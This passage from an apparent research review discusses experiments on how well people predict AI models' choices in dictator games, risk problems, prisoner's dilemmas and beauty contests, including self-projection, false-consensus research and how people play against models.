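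RPA and its confidence intervals can't go below zero, so the 95% interval for the second risk problem, 0.014 to 0.328, doesn't establish that people expected the model to differ from them in the right direction. The upper ends are more informative. The highest is 0.446, in the halved dictator game, so all nine intervals rule out predictions at least as close to GPT-4o as to people.

The predictions for the first risk problem are unlikely to have gone in the wrong direction by chance. The difference between choices and predictions was 4.49 tokens, with a standard error of about 1.6 based on how much both varied. The difference is also more than two standard errors in five of the other eight problems. In the second risk problem, the halved dictator game and the beauty contest, it is small enough that participants may have expected the model to choose just as people do on average.

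Some participants may have asked a chatbot for help. He and colleagues recorded who copied text from the page, which 33 people did at least once. Leaving them out lowers RPA in every problem, to between 0.05 and 0.17, so if anything the full sample slightly overstates how well people predict unaided.

### Did participants just guess the middle?

Participants with no idea what a chatbot would do might guess the middle of the permitted range. Where people's own choices also average near the middle, such guesses would look like anthropomorphic projection. In the beauty contest, the middle is 50, and people chose 51 on average and predicted 49 for the chatbot. In the prisoner's dilemma, the middle is also 50, 57% of people cooperated and the average prediction was 51%. These two results can't show whether people expected a human-like choice or had no expectation. The same problem affects the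 second risk problem, where the prediction was 97 and the middle is 100, and the delay problem, where the prediction was 282 and the middle is 275.

The 100-token dictator game is a better test because its middle, 50, is very close to GPT-4o's choice of 48.94. If everyone had guessed 50, RPA would have been 0.96. Instead, the average prediction was 31.68 and RPA was 0.20. The result was the same in the 300-token version, where the middle was 150, the model chose 143 and the prediction was 90.

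However, a milder form of the objection fits the data well. If most participants predict roughly what people do and a few guess the middle of the range, the average prediction should lie between the average human choice and the middle. It did in eight of the nine problems, including the first risk problem, where the middle and GPT-4o's choice were on opposite sides of the average human choice. In the ninth, the beauty contest, the average human choice was within a token of the middle. In the other problems, the average prediction may have been slightly closer to GPT-4o's choice because some participants guessed, rather than because they knew anything about the model.

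Most participants would have predicted GPT-4o's choices better by always guessing the middle of the range. When He and colleagues put all the problems on a scale from 0 to 100, the average participant missed GPT-4o's choice by a little over 30 points. Always guessing the middle would have given an error of about 20 points, and always guessing the average human choice about 28. Individual predictions were worse than either rule because they varied so much. In the 100-token dictator game, their standard deviation was 26 tokens.

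Participants who used generative AI at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than those who used it less, and paid subscribers were no more accurate than non-subscribers. This is perhaps unsurprising, because people who use a chatbot for writing or looking things up rarely see how it divides money or places a bet.

He and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might expect models to make human-like choices. People may think that developers design models to behave like humans, or they may find the question hard and make the easiest guess, which is whatever a person would choose. One survey result fits the second explanation better. Participants who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to humans' were about 3 points more accurate about GPT-4o than the others. If a mistaken belief in similarity were causing the errors, these participants should have been less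 accurate. But this result is only a correlation with the answer to one general question.

### Does the result depend on GPT-4o?

The participants predicted the choices of an unnamed chatbot, so they may have had a different one in mind from the one tested. He and his colleagues put the same questions to three other models available at the time. The next table gives each model's average choice, with the RPA of the participants' original predictions for that model in brackets.

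| Problem | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First risk problem | 21.42 (0.230) | 100.00 (0.066) | 31.59 (0.479) |
| Second risk problem | 99.94 (0.620) | 119.17 (0.184) | 100.00 (0.615) |
| Delay | 224.38 (0.239) | 150.02 (0.121) | 165.00 (0.135) |
| Dictator game, 100 tokens | 31.39 (0.938) | 88.86 (0.072) | 0.00 (0.122) |
| Dictator game, 200 tokens | 27.36 (–) | 100.00 (–) | 100.00 (–) |
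| Dictator game, 300 tokens | 122.49 (0.238) | 150.00 (0.144) | 25.65 (0.134) |
| Doubled dictator game | 22.89 (0.275) | 100.00 (0.052) | 86.80 (0.064) |
| Halved dictator game | 27.93 (0.506) | 100.00 (0.025) | 17.60 (0.131) |
| Prisoner's dilemma (% cooperating) | 93.17 (0.128) | 0.00 (0.107) | 50.30 (0.876) |
| Beauty contest | 33.84 (0.123) | 22.00 (0.072) | 33.00 (0.117) |

Five of these scores are above 0.5, meaning that the average prediction was closer to the model's choice than to people's. Three are for GPT-4o mini (the second risk problem, the 100-token dictator game and the halved dictator game), and two are for Gemini 1.5 Flash (the second risk problem and the prisoner's dilemma). In all five cases, the model chose much as people did. In the halved dictator game, for example, GPT-4o mini gave 27.93 tokens and people gave 27.89, a gap so small that the RPA of 0.506 means very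 little.

The preregistration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions*, excludes any problem in which the average choices of people and the model are within 0.1 standard deviations of each other, because chance would then largely determine the score. This rule removed nothing from the planned analysis, which used only GPT-4o. If applied to the other models, it would remove GPT-4o mini's score in the halved dictator game and Gemini 1.5 Flash's in the first risk problem. The other four scores above 0.5 would remain.

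He et al. observe that people's predictions fit the two smaller models better than the two larger ones, but participants still misjudged some of the smaller models' choices. They didn't expect GPT-4o mini to cooperate 93% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, or Gemini 1.5 Flash to keep every token in the 100-token dictator game.

No single prediction could have been accurate for all four models. Their gifts in the 100-token dictator game ranged from 0 to 89 tokens, and their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0% to 93%. Predicting the human average for an unnamed chatbot is therefore defensible. It may be fairer to compare the predictions with the average choice of all four models. All nine predictions, including the one for the first risk problem, differed from the human average in the direction of the models' average, but each was still closer to the human average,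 covering 9% to 49% of the gap.

In two of the problems, the average prediction was far from every model's choice, so it hardly matters which model participants had in mind. In the delay problem, the average prediction was 282 tokens. The four models' requests ranged from 150 to 224, which is far more patient than people's 300. In the beauty contest, the average prediction was 49, close to people's 51, while the models chose much lower numbers, between 22 and 34.

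### Predicting right and wrong answers

People also rely on human patterns when they predict how a model will do on questions with correct answers. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured the difficulty of each problem by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, and its success was unrelated to how hard they were for adults.

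Then 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular problem, and 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But the estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. People were too optimistic about problems they found easy and too pessimistic about those they found hard.

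Dreyfuss and Raux describe this with a formula much like He and colleagues'. The difficulty that people expect a problem to have for an AI is

λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. The average prediction in He and colleagues' theory can also be written as a weighted average, with weight 1 − r on the human choice and r on the model's choice, so 1 − r plays the same role as λ.

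When difficulty rose by ten percentage points, participants lowered their estimates by about 7 points for a person and about 3 for ChatGPT. The difference may arise because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths than a random person, and a more able solver's success should fall less as problems get harder. To allow for this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who had the highest opinion of the person they were judging. These participants lowered their estimates by 3.5 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. Participants therefore seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths.

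This mistake differs from expecting a model to behave like the average person. In maths, people can adjust their predictions for a machine's ability because they know what counts as a better answer, but a larger gift or a riskier bet is not better in that sense. This may be why participants' predictions in He and colleagues' experiment stayed so close to the human average.

Seeing a model's answers doesn't necessarily stop people from expecting it to perform like a person, because they interpret the answers with that same expectation. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers and asked for a new estimate of its performance on another problem. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one. These inferences are sensible for a person, but ChatGPT's failures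 were spread evenly across easy and hard problems, so failing an easy one was no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants got much more feedback. They made 60 decisions about whether to send a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw each time whether the answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When it was presented as a plain "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Many people can therefore learn from experience what a model does well, and a less human presentation seems to help.

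The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dewey is a chatbot that answers questions about raising children, and most of its answers were very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some of its real mistakes. These were all equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might plausibly make. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one would be a plausible mistake, while advice on baby food would not. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen plausible mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen implausible ones.

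In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences across a much wider range of questions. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements on 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

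When people did change their expectations of a model, they could go badly wrong. In one example, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out where a football player ended up after the team swapped positions. This made people more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. According to MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, people were worse at generalising in this way about models than about other people.

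Vafa and colleagues also concluded that larger models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people trust them with questions they can't answer. They trained BERT, a small language model, to reproduce people's judgements, and used it to score how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, but worst (0.379) for a user who requires 99% confidence.

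The second result is weaker than it sounds, because all eight scores at the 99% threshold were between 0.379 and 0.392 and came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score at that threshold mostly measures how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. By that measure, people gave every model, large or small, roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. The study is better evidence that people fail to foresee models' mistakes in general than that GPT-4 misled them the most.

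Seeing a model's explanations can make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted models' answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanation of its earlier answer raised their accuracy from 61% to 63% and their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

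People can also misjudge a model when they have written its instructions themselves. Participants in *Neural Transparency* (2025) wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support, then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. They overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones, compared with measurements of the model's internal activity. Yet their predictions of empathy correlated with those measurements at 0.68, so they could tell which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot. In contrast, participants in the study by He and colleagues showed little ability to predict how a model's choices would shift when the terms of a dictator game changed.

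### Would people predict newer models better?

He and colleagues call for tests on newer models, but nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with one. The closest recent study, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), is about what people think a model should do rather than what they think it will do. In it, 1,153 people in the UK rated how socially appropriate each possible split of £10 was, when made either by a person or by a model acting for a person. They could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, so they were predicting one another's judgements rather than a model's choices. Offers from a model received lower ratings overall, although the most common response did not change. People can evidently judge models and people by much the same standard of fairness and still be wrong about how models divide money.

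Researchers could compare the predictions from January 2025 with any newer model's choices, since participants didn't know which chatbot they were predicting. The predictions would look much better for at least one model, DeepSeek-R1, which gave 28% of its money in Li and Shirado's dictator game. The average prediction was 32%, and GPT-4o gave 49%. People would be nearly right about DeepSeek-R1 only because its choices were closer to what they already expected. He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may match people's expectations better. Those expectations may also have changed since January 2025, so only a new experiment can measure perceived alignment now.

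Such an experiment would have to specify the model's context as well as its name. Sun and colleagues found that context changed the choices of the most advanced models in their sample more than those of the others. They suggest that these models may use the context to infer what the user believes and wants. To predict such a model's choice, people would need to know what information the model has about the user and what it is likely to infer from it.

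## Do people expect a model to share their own preferences?

An average prediction can't show whether a generous person expects a more generous model than a selfish person does. He and colleagues therefore also tested for self-projection, the tendency to expect a model's choices to resemble one's own. For each problem, they fitted a straight line to the participants' answers:

prediction of GPT-4o's choice = α + ρ × (own choice − average own choice)

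Here α is the average prediction. The slope ρ is how much the prediction rises, on average, when a participant's own choice is one token higher. If ρ is 0.5, two people whose gifts differ by 20 tokens make predictions that differ by 10 on average.

GPT-4o had no information about the participants, so its average gift in the 100-token dictator game was 49 tokens regardless of who was predicting. Participants who knew this would all have predicted 49, and ρ would have been zero. This benchmark of zero applies only to a model without information about its user. If a chatbot could draw on past conversations, generous users might be right to expect larger gifts from it.

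The slope relating people's predictions to their own choices was above zero in all nine problems, at 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma and between 0.35 and 0.49 in the others. On the fitted line for the 100-token dictator game, someone who gives nothing predicts that GPT-4o will give 22 tokens, and someone who gives half predicts 40. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators predicted a cooperation rate of about 58% and defectors about 43%. The true rate was 10%.

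The slope is lower in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the game allows only two choices. Someone who barely prefers to cooperate makes the same choice as someone who would never defect, so the choice is a crude measure of preference. Participants' own choices explained 8% of the variation in their predictions about GPT-4o in this game, 12% in the 100-token dictator game and 25% in the second risk problem, so most of the variation had other causes.

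A slope of 0.35 could arise if every participant shifted their prediction toward their own choice by the same fraction, or if about a third predicted exactly their own choice and the rest ignored it.

People also project more than their preferences. The slope was 0.40 in the beauty contest, where preferences hardly matter, so participants seem to have expected the model to reason as they did.

### Did participants just repeat their own answers?

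Participants made their predictions minutes after their own choices, so they may have remembered a number and entered it again. He and colleagues checked this with the 200-token dictator game, which participants predicted but never played. Choices in the other four dictator games explained 11% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while those in the two risk problems explained only 1% to 4%. With gifts expressed as shares of the money available, the slopes on the two plain dictator games were 0.42 and 0.44, about the same as when people predicted a game they had played.

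Predictions about risk showed the same pattern. Participants' choices in one risk problem explained about 13% of the variation in their predictions for the other, and their choices in dictator games explained 5% at most. A habit of entering large numbers everywhere could produce some positive slopes, but it can't explain why choices of the same kind were much better predictors.

He and colleagues conclude that participants project traits such as generosity, not just particular answers. The check rules out copying a number, but participants could still be remembering a fraction, because someone who gave 50 of 100 tokens can easily predict 100 of 200. A cleaner test would have some participants predict before they choose. Krueger and Clement (1994) varied the order this way in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, where students estimated what other students would do, and the order made no difference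 to the estimates.

### How self-projection combines with the human average

The previous section described r, the share of the model's bias that people anticipate. The full formula in He and colleagues' theory includes both r and ρ:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × bias

Since the bias is the model's choice minus the average human choice, the same formula can be written as a weighted average of three choices:

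prediction = ρ × own choice + r × model's choice + (1 − ρ − r) × average human choice

In the 100-token dictator game, the weights are about 0.35 on the participant's own choice, 0.20 on GPT-4o's and 0.45 on the average person's. For someone who gives nothing, the formula produces about 22 tokens (0.20 × 49 + 0.45 × 27), where 49 is GPT-4o's choice and 27 is the average person's.

Some values of ρ and r have a simple meaning:

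- If ρ is 0 and r is 1, beliefs are correct, and everyone predicts 49.
- If ρ is above 0 and r is 1, predictions average 49, but generous people predict more and selfish people less.
- If ρ is 0 and r is below 1, everyone predicts the same number, and it is too close to the human average of 27.
- If ρ and r add up to 1, each person predicts a mixture of their own choice and the model's, and the average person's choice has no weight.

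The positive slopes rule out any version with a ρ of zero, and the low RPA scores rule out any version with an r of 1. The average prediction of 32 tokens also counts against the mixture of oneself and the model, in which people have a fair idea of what the model does but pull their predictions towards what they would do themselves. This explanation is more appealing because it needs only one bias, but with a ρ of 0.35, r would have to be 0.65 and the average prediction would be 41 tokens.

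He and colleagues tested the mixture in every problem by repeatedly resampling their participants and recalculating ρ + r. The sum ranged from 0.28 to 0.60, and all nine 95% intervals were below 1. In the first risk problem, using the signed value of −0.22 for r instead of the RPA lowers the sum from 0.52 to 0.15.

The weight left over for the average person doesn't prove that participants knew what the average person does. Any shared expectation, such as a number near the middle of the range, would have a similar effect on the estimates.

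### Correcting for careless choices

Someone who means to give 30 tokens may enter 40 by mistake. Such errors make self-projection look weaker than it is, because they add variation to people's recorded choices without changing what people expect of the model. If errors caused half the variance in recorded choices, the measured slope of expectations on choices would be half the true one.

To correct for this, He and colleagues predicted each participant's choice from that person's choices in related problems, then estimated the slope using the predicted choice instead of the recorded one. A slip in one problem should be unrelated to choices in another, so the predicted choice should mostly reflect the person's preference.

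The method needs related problems, so it can be used only for the two risk problems and the four dictator games that participants played. The slopes rose in all six; they had ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, and now range from 0.41 to 0.55. The mixture of oneself and the model still fails with these higher slopes, but less clearly, because one of the intervals for ρ + r now reaches 0.98.

The correction assumes that choices in related games affect a prediction only through the preference behind the choice being corrected. This assumption fails if a participant thinks back over several of their own gifts when making a prediction. Each dictator game has three related games, so He and colleagues could check whether all three gave the same slope. The slopes matched in every game except the doubled game, so the corrected slope for that game is less trustworthy.

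### Do people project themselves onto other people as much?

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other participants' average choices instead of a chatbot's. The next table compares the slopes in the two experiments, with the follow-up in the last two columns.

| Problem | ρ when predicting GPT-4o | ρ when predicting people | People's average choice | Average prediction for people |
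|---|---|---|---|---|
| First risk problem | 0.37 | 0.33 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Second risk problem | 0.44 | 0.36 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| Delay | 0.46 | 0.57 | 296.4 | 290.6 |
| Dictator game, 100 tokens | 0.35 | 0.55 | 20.1 | 23.9 |
| Dictator game, 300 tokens | 0.44 | 0.58 | 59.2 | 67.9 |
| Doubled dictator game | 0.49 | 0.47 | 20.7 | 24.5 |
| Halved dictator game | 0.38 | 0.59 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (% cooperating) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
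| Beauty contest | 0.40 | 0.44 | 49.3 | 48.5 |

The slope was lower for predictions about GPT-4o than for predictions about people in six problems and higher in three. On average, it was 0.87 times as large for GPT-4o, so people projected their own preferences onto the chatbot nearly as much as onto other people.

With every problem put on a scale from 0 to 100, the average predictions missed people's average choice by about 2 points and GPT-4o's by about 25. He and colleagues suggest that people may be better at predicting people, at least for now. But self-projection itself makes the average predictions for people look accurate. If every participant had predicted their own choice, the average prediction would have matched the average choice exactly, even though many individual predictions would have been far off. The errors cancel out because the predictors and the people they predict come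 from the same group. They can't cancel out in the same way for a model whose choice is far from the group's average.

The follow-up also casts doubt on how much people knew about GPT-4o's generosity, because it suggests that people may slightly overestimate gifts whoever is giving. In the first experiment, the average prediction for GPT-4o in the 100-token dictator game was 4.4 tokens above people's own average gift, and so slightly closer to GPT-4o's 49. In the follow-up, the average prediction for other people was 3.8 tokens above what others actually gave on average. The differences were also similar in the 300-token and doubled games. In the delay problem and the prisoner's dilemma, however, predictions moved further towards GPT-4o's choices than a similar error in predicting other people would explain.

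These comparisons are rough because the two groups took part eight months apart, and the second group was older (44 on average, compared with 37) and gave less in the dictator games.

### Does experience reduce self-projection?

People who know chatbots well might rely less on their own preferences when predicting a chatbot's choices. To test this, He and colleagues pooled the nine problems, again on a scale from 0 to 100, and estimated how much ρ differed between one group of participants or answers and the rest. A negative difference means less self-projection in that group.

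| Group | Difference in ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI at least two days a week | −0.056 | 0.052 |
| Has used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek | +0.082 | 0.040 |
| Pays for a subscription | −0.001 | 0.072 |
| Agrees that AI makes decisions similar to people's | +0.033 | 0.045 |
| Agrees that AI makes better decisions than people | +0.019 | 0.017 |
| Took longer than the median time for that problem | −0.055 | 0.024 |
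| Took longer than their own median time | −0.048 | 0.036 |
| Identifies as a woman | +0.005 | 0.018 |

All these differences are small compared with a typical slope of 0.4. Only two are more than twice their standard error, and one of those suggests that people who had used a chatbot projected more, not less. With eight comparisons, one or two such results could easily be due to chance. The standard errors may also be too small, because they don't account for similarities among each person's nine answers. When participants predicted other people's choices in the follow-up, taking longer made no difference.

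The data don't rule out a useful effect of experience. The 95% interval for frequent users extends to −0.16, which would cut the typical slope by two-fifths. The results for single problems are no clearer. Frequent users' slope was 0.27 higher than other participants' in the first risk problem and 0.22 lower in the beauty contest.

### Is it a mistake to start from oneself?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people are wrong to expect others to be like them. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In one study, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that more than 60% of students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that fewer than 30% would. In *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári describe a 1985 review of 115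 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, repeats an argument he first made in 1989 that neither group of students need be irrational, even though they can't both be right about the same percentage. A person's own choice is a sample of one from the population. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions, and one draws blue and the other red. The first should then expect more blue chips in the bag than the second does. If a single chip were no evidence, a second chip would be no evidence either, and nobody could learn anything from even 100,000 chips.

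Dawes also shows how people can estimate others' answers more accurately by using their own. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One says yes only to the first question, and the other two say yes only to the second. Each then estimates what share of the three said yes to each question. If everyone guesses one half, the average squared error is 1/36, or about 0.028. If everyone guesses 5/9 for the question they said yes to and 4/9 for the one they said no to, it falls to 2/81, or about 0.025. The person in the minority does worse this way, but the two in the majority do better.

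How much weight one's own choice deserves depends on what else one knows. Krueger and Clement give the formula for someone who starts out thinking that every proportion of blue chips is equally likely. After drawing k blue chips in n draws, that person should estimate the share of blue as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone who draws one blue chip should estimate that 67% of the chips are blue, and someone who draws one red chip should estimate 33%. Their estimates should therefore differ by 33 points. In the follow-up experiment, cooperators' and defectors' predictions of other people's cooperation differed by only 22 points, so people with no other information would have been justified in projecting their own choices onto others more than they did.

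A similar calculation works for choices measured in tokens. If gifts and beliefs about the average gift both follow a bell curve, the right slope is

u² / (u² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of people's gifts and u is the standard deviation of the predictor's uncertainty about the average gift. In the follow-up's 100-token dictator game, s was 22.5 and the slope was 0.55. That slope is right only for someone with a u of about 25 tokens. Someone who thought every average from 0 to 100 equally likely would have a u of 29. Adults who have seen people share things all their lives should know more than that, although few of them will have seen this particular game.

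### Does the argument extend to models?

A participant's own gift is direct evidence about other participants, who belong to the same population, but it can only be indirect evidence about GPT-4o. A generous person may infer that people in general are generous, and then that a model trained on human writing will be generous too. The expected slope for the model is therefore the slope for people multiplied by the number of tokens the model's gift should rise for each one-token rise in people's average gift.

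In the 100-token dictator game, the slopes of 0.35 and 0.55 imply that participants expected GPT-4o's gift to rise by about 0.6 tokens for each extra token in people's average gift. Someone who believed that developers build models to choose as people do could reasonably expect this. That belief would explain both the positive slope and why predictions stay close to the human average. The participant would then be wrong about the model but not about how to use evidence.

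Participants also had good reason to be much less sure about a chatbot's choices than about other people's, but that doesn't justify relying more on their own preferences to predict what the chatbot would choose. Much of the uncertainty is about how the company trained the model, and a person's own generosity isn't evidence about that training.

A zero slope is therefore the right benchmark for people who know what GPT-4o does, but not necessarily for people who have to guess. The slopes do show that generous and selfish people expect different things from the same model, which matters for delegation even if they all reasoned sensibly.

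### What would separate inference from bias?

If people treat their own choice as evidence of what others would choose, they should give it no more weight than the choice of a random stranger from the same population. Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether they agreed that criticism or scolding hurt them terribly, and told each how one other student had answered. The students then estimated how many people would agree. Their own answer changed the estimate by 21 points, while the other student's changed it by less than 10.

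In another of Krueger and Clement's experiments, students read about the Stanford study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. Those who would have worn it gave estimates about 20 points higher than the others. The researchers then asked the students to suppose they had met 20 randomly chosen participants who had all agreed. The gap should have shrunk to less than 5 points, but it was still 15.

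Warnings and feedback didn't help much either. Krueger and Clement had 122 students estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves, such as "I like poetry". Students tended to overestimate agreement more for statements they agreed with themselves, even when they had read about the bias and saw the true percentage after each estimate. If they had given their own answers the right weight, their errors would have been unrelated to those answers. But their own answers were also useful, because without them the estimates would have had almost no relation to how many people agreed with each statement.

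Krueger and Clement didn't pay students for accuracy, and two experiments that did got a different result. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2001), participants who saw some other people's choices gave their own choice too little weight, not too much.

In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) then tested whether the ease of getting this information matters. In groups of four, 128 students each decided whether to start a lottery that took €2 from every member and gave €10 to one of them at random. They then estimated how many of 12 people in other groups had started one, and earned €15 if their answer was exactly right. Some students were told how many lotteries their own group had started. Others saw only their own payoff, from which they could work out the number. For example,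 a student who began with €10, started a lottery and ended with €16 could tell that the group had started two.

When students saw the number, those who had started a lottery gave lower estimates than the rest of their group in seven of the nine groups whose members had chosen differently. When students had to infer the number, those who had started a lottery gave higher estimates in all ten such groups. Engelmann and Strobel attribute this to students failing to process available information rather than to self-centredness. Students who had to infer the number also spent less time on their estimates, so many probably never realised that their payoff was informative.

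Causes other than inference and egocentrism can also produce a positive slope. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the false consensus effect is larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation. He and colleagues' problems are precise about money, but participants may have pictured different users when they read that the chatbot was choosing on someone's behalf. Participants who pictured a user like themselves would have had a reason to predict that the chatbot would choose as they did. Expectations can also shape choices. Someone who believes that most people give half may give half for that reason, and expect a chatbot to follow the same custom.

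An experiment could separate these explanations by showing participants what GPT-4o chose in one dictator game before they predict its choice in another. He and colleagues gave participants no such information. The model's earlier gift is much better evidence of what it will choose than the participant's own gift, so participants who reason from evidence should nearly stop using their own. The experiment could show some participants the gift itself and others only a payoff from which they could calculate it, because the lottery experiment suggests that people who learn a model's choice only through its results may keep relying on their own choices.

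## What do people expect of a model they play against?

Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues predicted the choices of a chatbot they would never play against. People who play against a model have to act on their expectations, because the model's choice affects what they earn. Their play is therefore indirect evidence of what they expect. For example, someone who offers a model less money than they would offer a person may expect it to accept less, or may care less about the model.

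The way people play against models seems to conflict with what people predict models will do. People expected GPT-4o, acting for a user, to choose much as people do, but some people play against models as if they expected an opponent more rational than a person.

### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used a beauty contest with three players. In April 2024, 72 university students competed for £3, which went to the player whose guess was closest to two-thirds of the group's average. They played first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as "advanced".

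The average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, and 38% guessed higher, by an average of 7. Three students (4.2%) chose zero, the game-theoretic solution, against other students, and eleven (15.3%) chose it against the models. Without the zeros, the average guess was 30.5 against other students and 27.2 against the models.

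Barak and Costa-Gomes then asked the students to explain their guesses against the models. Six of the eleven who chose zero expected the models to reason their way to zero or to know similar games already. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that all three players would tie and share the prize. Any shared number would produce a tie, but at zero nobody can win outright by going lower. The students gave these explanations after they had chosen, so some may be justifications rather than the real reasons.

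GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had chosen 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave them the problem in February 2024. Students who expected the models to choose zero lost nothing by their mistake, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. Even a guess of zero wins, because the average is then 33 and the target 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Their expectation would have been closer for GPT-4o, which guessed 24 on average in He and colleagues' beauty contest.

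This feature of the game also makes it hard to infer what a student expected. A student who guessed 5 and one who guessed 45 may both have expected the models to choose 50. A rough estimate is possible for students who aimed exactly at the target. If both opponents choose m, a guess of x hits the target when

x = (2/3) × (2m + x)/3, or x = 4m/7

A guess of 29 then implies that the student expected the opponents to choose about 51, and a guess of 23 implies about 40. On this estimate, the average student expected the models to guess lower than people, but still well above zero.

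The order of the games is a more serious problem, because every student played against people before playing against the models. Some may have guessed lower against the models only because they'd had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, students played the game used for the comparison first. Without that session's 18 students, the difference in average guesses falls from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that increase could also be due to chance (p = 0.066).

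Barak and Costa-Gomes conclude that students with high strategic ability were the most likely to choose zero against the models, but their figures for this group conflict. They identify 12 such students, but their statistical test compares 17 students with the other 55. One passage implies that four of the high-ability students chose zero against the models, and another implies that at least six did.

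### When a model decides for the other player

Concern for others matters much more in the five games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) than in a beauty contest, where it hardly matters. The main experiment had 2,905 participants, recruited online in the UK. About 1,900 of them made each decision twice, once with their partner choosing personally and once with ChatGPT choosing for the partner. In both cases, the partner was a real person who could receive the money. ChatGPT's choices came from a version released in January 2023.

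| Participant's decision | Partner chooses | ChatGPT chooses for the partner | ChatGPT's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends money | 74% | 62% | Often sent it |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | Returned little |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination game: gives the most common answer | 69% | 60% | Rarely gave it |
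| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Offered more than people |
| Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 | Accepted less than people |

The stag hunt gives the clearest evidence about expectations. A player who cooperates earns 8 units if the partner also cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. A player who defects earns 5 if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. Even someone who cares only about money does better on average by cooperating if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Participants cooperated less when ChatGPT chose for the partner, which suggests that they were less confident it would cooperate. ChatGPT always cooperated, so those who defected earned 5 units instead of 8.

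In the coordination game, two players each name one of five planets and earn 5 units if they match and 2 if they don't. Most people named Earth, but fewer did so when ChatGPT was choosing for the partner. Their doubts about ChatGPT were justified in this game, because it rarely gave the most common answer.

Expectations can't explain why people returned less money in the trust game, because the other side had already chosen before they decided how much to return. Participants may have cared less about the partner's payoff, or felt less obliged to reward a decision the partner hadn't personally made. The lower offers in the ultimatum game could reflect either less concern for the partner's payoff or a belief that ChatGPT would accept less.

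Participants' answers to a questionnaire suggest that they expected less of AI than of people. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated AI 2.08 for trustworthiness and cooperation and people 2.25. They also said they cared less about equality when AI made the partner's decision (2.99 compared with 3.26).

These results are more consistent with distrust of AI than with an expectation that it will play rationally. Rational players have good reason to cooperate in the stag hunt if they expect each other to cooperate, and to name Earth if they know that most people do. Participants who found AI's decisions harder to predict also reacted more strongly to AI. Experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference.

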